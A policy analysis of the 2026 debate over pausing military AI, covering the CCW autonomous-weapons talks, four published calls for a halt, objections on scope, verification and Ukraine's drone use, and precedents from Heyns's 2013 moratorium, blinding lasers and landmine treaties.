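Switzerland presided over the conference through its ambassador Julien Thöni, and its foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward". According to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), the ministry said that all 128 participating states, including the main military powers, had accepted the need for an instrument on autonomous weapons, which showed that progress was possible despite geopolitical tensions. Most states had wanted a mandate for a binding treaty, but the consensus rule made that impossible for now. The ministry acknowledged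 that the main work was still to come.

After the conference, the ICRC (2026) said it regretted that states had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the decision an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. In *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council on 24 November, Spoljaric (2026) insisted that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

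Comparing the old and new mandates gives some support to both sides. For the past three years the experts had to produce elements of an instrument, and now they have to produce the instrument itself. That is progress, and the 2028 deadline matches Schialer's plan. But both mandates require consensus and leave open the instrument's legal status, which still divides states as it did in 2023. The new mandate also specifies less about content than the draft from 2 a.m. that morning, which would at least have promised prohibitions.

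The choice of words matters less than the veto, because Russia could have accepted "negotiate" and still blocked the finished protocol in 2028. If the protocol had passed, Russia could have declined to join, since CCW protocols bind only the states that accept them. A country may still want to prevent a treaty it can stay out of, because if most other states accept the treaty, people will judge that country's conduct against it.

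The convention does allow negotiations to start without consensus. Under Article 8, a majority of its members, 65 of 128, can have a conference convened to consider a new protocol. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, just enough if all of them also agreed to use this procedure. But the conference would have to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus, so the same opponents could probably block it at that stage. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

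### Most military AI is outside the CCW talks

Even if the Geneva talks had fully succeeded, they would not have covered most of the AI that prompted *Nature*'s editorial. The experts' working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, so a system has to do all three to be covered.

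The drones in the test near Bakhmut fit that definition, since they searched an area and attacked what they found. The drone in Zaporizhzhia probably does too. Lavender doesn't, because an officer approves each name and a pilot or another soldier carries out the attack. Maven doesn't either, because it recommended the school in Minab to people who then decided to strike it. Claude is even further from the definition when an officer uses it to summarise intelligence reports.

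The ICRC's two proposed bans would not necessarily have prevented the deaths in Zaporizhzhia either. The drone's software appears to have looked for objects such as propane tanks, so it was not designed to target people. A lawyer would have to show that its effects were too unpredictable, or rely on further limits, such as a ban on using these weapons in cities. The weapon near Bakhmut is an easier case, because its maker said it would kill everything it saw.

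There are good reasons to deal with autonomous weapons separately. They are easier to define than military AI as a whole, and a treaty that also covered logistics software and translation programs would have even more opponents. With decision support, existing law can also judge the conduct of at least one person. Human Rights Watch leaves autonomous weapons out of its briefing on decision support because it wants a different remedy for each.

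The boundary between autonomous weapons and decision support is less firm in practice than on paper. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a target counts as intervening, so the system is classed as decision support, although one Israeli officer described his role as a rubber stamp. If a treaty banned machines that attack without intervention, an army could escape the ban by adding a button and an officer to approve each attack. This change could protect people only if the officer had the time and information to say no. Human Rights Watch therefore asks states to make sure that nominal human approval doesn't hide what is in effect an automated decision.

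Under the current definition, much of the "AI in the targeting cycle" would fall outside the delayed treaty, although Van Rooijen's statement after the conference implied that the treaty would have covered it. States have discussed decision support at A Coruña and in the June exchanges, but have scheduled no negotiations on binding rules for it. They could therefore meet *Nature*'s condition for ending the halt in 2028 at the earliest for autonomous weapons, and there is no date for software that suggests targets.

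## What a pause would cover and whether it could work

No date has been set for agreeing laws on AI in war, so a pause on targeting software could last many years. What armies would lose in that time depends on what the pause covers. Nature's *Stop the use of AI in war until laws can be agreed* is the broadest of four calls published in 2026, since its title makes no exception for any kind of AI.

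### Four calls for a halt

On 27 March the group Article 36 asked states to stop using AI "as a basis for target recommendations" until international rules are in place. An army that complied could still use AI to translate intercepted calls or schedule truck repairs. The group also described the rules it wants, so it is fairly clear when the halt should end. These rules would stop armies from relying on AI as the primary basis for a decision to kill, let people keep their personal data out of targeting systems, and require states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results.

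A much larger coalition followed on 15 June, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* asks states to stop using AI in military targeting and companies to stop supplying it. Amnesty International, Article 36 and dozens of Google employees signed it. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* reported more than 200 signatories, and the published list has 137 organisations and 165 individuals.

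Only one of the coalition's demands would expire. Companies could resume selling armies decision support for non-lethal purposes once accountability, human control, oversight and transparency become possible. The demands about targeting have no end date or condition. The signatories write that "at present" neither a human reviewer nor guardrails in the model can prevent the harm. Better safeguards might therefore change their minds, but they don't specify which safeguards would.

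In July more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met at the Vatican (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Their declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), has the narrowest military scope of the four. The participants want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, and insist that no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch. They don't define "reckless", so a state could presumably keep software that helps analysts read radar data. They also want a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development, which goes well beyond military use.

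| Call | What would stop | Who would have to act | When the halt would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature, March | AI in war | Armed forces | When states agree on laws |
| Article 36, March | AI as a basis for target recommendations | States | When international rules and guardrails are in place |
| Access Now and others, June | AI in military targeting | States | No end stated |
| Access Now and others, June | Sales of AI for choosing targets | Companies | No end stated |
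| Access Now and others, June | Sales of other decision support to armies | Companies | When accountability and human control are possible |
| Rome declaration, July | Automated launch decisions and "reckless" AI in nuclear systems | States, through a treaty | No end stated |

Every call except the Rome declaration would cover Lavender and the Maven list that included the school in Minab. *Nature*'s halt would also cover the drone in Zaporizhzhia, but Article 36's would not, because that group makes separate proposals for autonomous weapons.

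*Nature* wants the pause to last until laws are agreed, but it is not entirely clear what would count as agreement. If the expert group in Geneva produces a non-binding text in 2028, people will disagree about whether states have agreed on laws. They will also disagree if there is a treaty but Russia and the United States refuse to join it.

Making the pause last until laws are agreed could speed up the talks. A state that dislikes new rules can now stall the talks without losing anything, because its army keeps using AI in the meantime. During a pause, stalling would keep its army from using AI, so the state would have a reason to negotiate quickly, though perhaps also to settle for weak rules. This works only on states that observe the pause, and those that have stalled the talks are the least likely to do so.

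### Two replies to the editorial

On 31 March, *Nature* published a short reply from two Ukrainian researchers, *AI used in warfare needs a strong ethical framework* (Suchikova and Nazarovets, 2026). It proposed using the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They began as guidance on who should control data about Indigenous peoples, and researchers later adapted them to wartime. Berdyansk State Pedagogical University's *AI and the present* (2026) puts them as four questions: whether AI protects civilians or only makes an army better at striking, whether people control their data when armies use it, who is responsible for a decision made with AI, and whether systems that can harm civilians are permissible.

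Most of the debate leaves out the question about data. People in Gaza had no say in whether their phone records went into a targeting program. A right to refuse would be hard to enforce against an enemy that intercepts calls, and fighters would use it too, but it could restrain companies that hold data about their own customers. Researchers still lack the comparison needed to answer the question about civilian benefit. The last question can't be answered for AI alone, because almost any weapon can harm civilians. Principles like these could guide the people who write the rules, but they are too general for an officer to use in deciding which program to switch off.

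Okaiyeto and colleagues, most of them agricultural engineers in Beijing, supported the editorial and gave more detail on what a treaty should contain. They want a ban on the most dangerous autonomous weapons, limits on where and for how long armies may use the others, legal responsibility at every stage from design to the review after a strike, and regular reporting. Armies would repeat their legal reviews throughout a system's life, because updates can change how approved software behaves. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports growing support for this combination of bans and limits, although states still disagree about which weapons to ban and which to limit.

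The proposed convention fits the editorial less well than its supporters suggest. They endorse a halt to all AI in war, but the convention mostly regulates weapons, so it might not cover a program that ranks suspects for an officer. They also chose the CCW as the most plausible place to negotiate, months before its members dropped the word "negotiate" from their mandate. The supporters found some hope in a 2021 Chinese position paper that backed human control over weapons, but China has since declined to sign even the non-binding document at A Coruña.

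No published reply appears to reject *Nature*'s call outright. The main objections come from people writing about military AI in general or about bans on autonomous weapons, some of whom wrote years before the editorial.

### "AI" covers too many things

Military AI includes programs that sort satellite images, steer drones, predict engine failures and draft routine paperwork. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a criticism of one kind often doesn't apply to another, and that regulation generally shouldn't target "AI" as such. An officer who approves names on a target list may trust the software too readily, which is called automation bias, but that is no reason to switch off software that detects worn helicopter parts. A literal halt to AI in war would switch off both programs, and a crew could die if a worn part went unnoticed.

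The philosophers concede that law sometimes needs a broad term to set its scope and that "AI" may be unavoidable there, which helps *Nature*'s case. A short editorial can also leave the definitions to negotiators. But Article 36 shows that even a short appeal can specify which function to stop.

Applying a pause to a named function is also difficult, because an army may describe the same software differently. The IDF called the system behind the Lavender reports "simply a database". Another army could call its target list a summary of intelligence. Wood and colleagues recommend specifying whether a system advises, recommends or carries out an action, and how it fits in with the people around it. By that test, software that produces a "summary" is recommending targets if officers routinely bomb the addresses at the top.

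### What Ukraine would lose

A pause would be most dangerous for countries under attack. Even Anthropic's Amodei defended Ukraine's partially autonomous weapons. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports that AI has raised the accuracy of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by video, from 30–50% to around 80%.

An army would need 125 drones to hit 100 targets at 80% accuracy, 200 at 50% and about 333 at 30%. Without AI, Ukraine would need 1.6 to 2.7 times as many drones to do the same damage. Accuracy here means hitting the chosen target, so the figures don't show whether the target was the right one.

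Russia uses similar technology and would also lose accuracy if both sides stopped using it, but that might not reassure Ukraine. Jamming would defeat more drones, so the fighting would depend more on soldiers and artillery shells, which Russia has generally had in larger numbers.

A pause that exempted defenders would hardly restrain anyone, because most governments describe their own wars as defensive. The law of war avoids this problem by applying the same rules to both sides, whoever attacked first. A more promising approach is to exempt particular functions, such as shooting down incoming missiles or keeping a drone on a target a person has already chosen. Article 36's proposed halt on target recommendations would allow both, so the objection that a pause would hinder defenders is much stronger against *Nature*'s version.

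### Whether rivals would comply

OpenAI justified its Pentagon contract partly by pointing out that potential adversaries are adopting AI. Governments have the same worry about treaties. According to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*, they fear that accepting even a definition of autonomous weapons could restrict their armies and threaten their security. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, urged the United States in 2016 to keep resisting a ban on such weapons.

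The strength of this objection depends on what each army wants. Suppose two rival armies would each most like to be the only one with AI and least like to be the only one without it. If both also prefer a war without AI to one in which both have it, they face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual pause leaves both better off, but each can gain by cheating. The pause will probably last only if each can catch the other, which inspections can help them do.

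If an army would rather both sides had AI than neither, it would reject a pause even if it trusted its enemy completely, so inspections wouldn't help. Ukraine may be in that position because it is short of soldiers. The United States may be too, because it has more money and computing power for military AI than most of its enemies.

Rivals have agreed on something much narrower than a pause. In November 2024 the leaders of the United States and China affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) calls this an encouraging precedent but notes that the two leaders never defined how the commitment should work in practice. The two countries also gave up very little, because neither government is likely to want a computer to start a nuclear war. By contrast, the US military would lose its main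 AI system for targeting if it gave up Maven.

The same commentary recommends steps that require less trust, such as hotlines for incidents involving AI and advance notice of exercises with autonomous systems. Governments could start on these without a treaty. These steps might prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war, but they wouldn't take any targeting software out of use.

The Access Now coalition tries to get around reluctant governments by appealing to companies as well. Past refusals, by Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026, mostly led to a change of supplier. A joint refusal by all the leading developers would have more effect, but armies could still use models that anyone can download.

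### How to inspect software

Inspectors can count nuclear warheads, but an army could delete a targeting program from an ordinary data centre before an inspection and reinstall it afterwards. Okaiyeto and colleagues accept that a treaty on AI can't work like nuclear disarmament. They propose instead checking records of how an army tested and used a system, the criteria for selecting targets, purchase contracts, and soldiers' training and orders. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that negotiators drafting a treaty can adapt existing law and principles for AI rather than start from scratch.

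Such records would help an honest army prove that it had complied, but a dishonest army could falsify its own, so inspectors would need other evidence.

Autonomous weapons sometimes leave evidence at the scene, as the drones in Zaporizhzhia did. Decision-support software leaves none, and the public learned of Maven's part in the Minab strike only because officials talked to reporters. A sudden rise in the number of targets might suggest AI use, but an army can also prepare a long list by hand before a war.

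A halt that covers only use is especially easy to break, because an army can keep the software, train its officers on it and switch it back on within minutes. If a treaty also required armies to destroy the software, the halt would be harder to reverse, but nobody could be sure every copy was gone.

### Tools that might protect civilians

Some opponents of a ban think it could lead to more civilian deaths. *Killer Robots*, an article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, calls a ban on developing autonomous weapons premature and suggests that they might protect human rights. Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, described the same view in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, writing that its supporters think rejecting the technology altogether "could amount to not properly protecting life".

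The evidence that AI protects civilians is still mostly theoretical, and Article 36 counters that the pattern in real wars has been more attacks with little human evaluation. Heyns put the burden on anyone who wants to deploy a lethal robot to provide considerable proof that a specific use should be allowed in particular circumstances. Applied to decision support, this standard would let an army use a protective tool once somebody had shown that it worked. A halt to AI in war would still allow tests on stored video, but not trials in real operations.

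A pause could also exempt software that can only delay or stop an attack. Examples include an alert that someone has walked into the target area and a program that recognises a red cross on a roof. The checks added to Maven after Minab might also qualify. A halt without exceptions would switch them off with the rest of the system.

The exemption would need careful wording, because some protective tools can also encourage an attack. Israel's evacuation monitor might have shown a commander that a block was still full of families, or wrongly shown it as empty.

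The Access Now signatories would probably reject such exemptions. They argue that supposed technical fixes make AI in military decisions seem normal and help it spread. That is a real risk, but an army that also has to switch off its AI warnings may kill people those warnings would have saved.

### The 2013 call for national moratoria

*Nature*'s proposal closely resembles one from 2013, when Heyns recommended that every state stop testing, producing, acquiring, transferring and using lethal autonomous robots until an international framework for them existed. His proposal covered more activities than *Nature*'s but only one kind of weapon. A government could adopt such a moratorium by itself, without a treaty.

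Heyns thought the timing was good. People know little about the risks of a technology before it exists, but once it exists, those with an interest in it may be strong enough to prevent controls. His report cites David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) for this dilemma. Heyns also pointed out that armies first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and later armed them. In 2013 the governments able to build lethal robots were still saying they didn't plan to use them.

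The UN Human Rights Council debated the report on 30 May 2013. Wareham's *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) recorded statements by about two dozen states. Sierra Leone and Cuba supported the moratoria. Pakistan wanted to go further and ban the weapons, arguing that drones had shown how hard it is to restrict a technology once armies use it. Britain, the only state to oppose a ban openly, considered existing law sufficient. The United States pointed out that its Aegis and Patriot missile defences, in service for decades, already met the UN report's basic definition of an autonomous weapon.

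Russia was concerned that such machines could undermine the international legal system's ability to maintain "minimal legal order", but thirteen years later its diplomats in Geneva rejected the word "negotiate".

No major military power is known to have adopted the full moratorium. Heyns praised Pentagon Directive 3000.09 as a form of moratorium because it barred developing and fielding these weapons unless they passed special procedures. But the Pentagon wrote those procedures and could change them. A state that stopped alone would also have borne all the disadvantages of stopping, with no assurance that others would follow.

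The choice of forum also mattered. The European Union, Britain and the United States thought a human rights body was the wrong place for the subject, and Brazil and France suggested the CCW. The talks moved there, which made them subject to the consensus rule. By 2026 states still had not agreed the framework that a pause was meant to wait for, and armies were using the weapons.

*Nature* faces a harder task than Heyns did, because armies would have to give up systems they already rely on. But campaigners can now point to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and a school in Minab, whereas Heyns could only warn about what might happen.

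### Why states banned blinding lasers

States have banned a weapon before it became common. In 1988 Sweden proposed outlawing lasers as weapons against people, first informally in Geneva in April and then at a UN special session in New York in June. Both attempts failed, a sign that other states didn't want such a rule, according to a document in the ICRC's casebook. In 1995, CCW members adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons by consensus. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may take some comfort from this change in states' positions.

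In *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 report, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic presented the protocol on blinding lasers as a model for a ban on killer robots. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), Crootof agreed that autonomous weapons need new regulation but objected that the report ignored crucial distinctions between them and blinding lasers.

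No army depended on blinding lasers in 1995, and armies had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy soldier, whereas targeting software is already central to how several armies fight. The laser's harm was also specific and easy to picture, while the same targeting program may contribute to both lawful and unlawful strikes.

The protocol's wording is more useful as a model. Lasers, like AI, have many military uses. Armed forces use them to measure distance and guide bombs, so negotiators banned only laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. A similar approach to AI would ban a purpose or a function, which favours Article 36's proposal over a halt to AI as a whole. But such a ban would be harder to verify for AI. Engineers have to design a laser to blind people, and an inspector can examine its power and optics, whereas an officer can turn a general-purpose language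 model into a targeting tool by typing a question.

Critics of the laser ban also say that a rule about one technology may become outdated. An article in Just Security disputes the claim that people could never recover from laser blindness, citing medical progress, and argues that law should rely on principles. Software changes much faster than treatments for blindness, so a ban on frontier models that fail a certain test might be obsolete before it entered into force.

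### Landmines and cluster munitions

Ethik und Militär's *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons* (2014) describes how the campaign against killer robots, which began in 2013, copied the coalitions behind the bans on antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Mines and cluster bombs are a better comparison for AI than blinding lasers are, because armies had used mines and cluster bombs for decades and wanted to keep them.

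The CCW failed to agree on a ban on either landmines or cluster munitions, so sympathetic governments negotiated treaties outside it, where they could adopt a text without the consent of governments that didn't want a ban. In 1996 Canada invited states to negotiate a landmine treaty, which they signed in December 1997. After the CCW's 2006 Review Conference produced no mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions, Norway started separate talks that led to a treaty in 2008. Both campaigns had years of evidence from hospitals and minefields, and both sought a ban on use, production and stockpiling that was simple enough to check.

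Human Rights Watch (2016) concluded from past disarmament treaties that a ban on fully autonomous weapons was achievable and would be effective. In 2022 the organisation proposed moving the subject from the CCW to either the UN General Assembly, where the treaty banning nuclear weapons began, or independent talks, Common Dreams reported. The weak result of November 2026 makes that route more attractive, and 163 states have supported a UN resolution, which suggests that enough of them might take part.

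The drawback is that the most important armies may stay out. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the one on cluster munitions. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty that bans them. Membership doesn't guarantee compliance either. The Conversation's *What killer robots mean for the future of war* cites evidence that both Russia and Ukraine laid mines after the 2022 invasion, although Ukraine was a member of the landmine treaty. Several other European members have since left that treaty.

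Still, a treaty can influence an army that never joins. The United States never joined the mine ban treaty, but it used almost no antipersonnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2024, however, it announced that it would supply them to Ukraine. Stigma probably contributed to the restraint, and it works because people can see who laid a minefield or meet those it injured. A family bombed in its apartment can't tell whether an analyst or a program chose the target, so an army that secretly used banned software would risk less shame.

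Mines are also easy to give up for a country that isn't expecting an invasion. Many governments could give up targeting software just as easily, because they have none and aren't at war. Their signatures would do little for people in Gaza, Iran or Ukraine. A treaty could have more effect if it also banned sales, as the landmine treaty does. Companies in member states could then no longer supply armies outside it. But Palantir, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, and the United States voted against even the resolution that called for negotiations.
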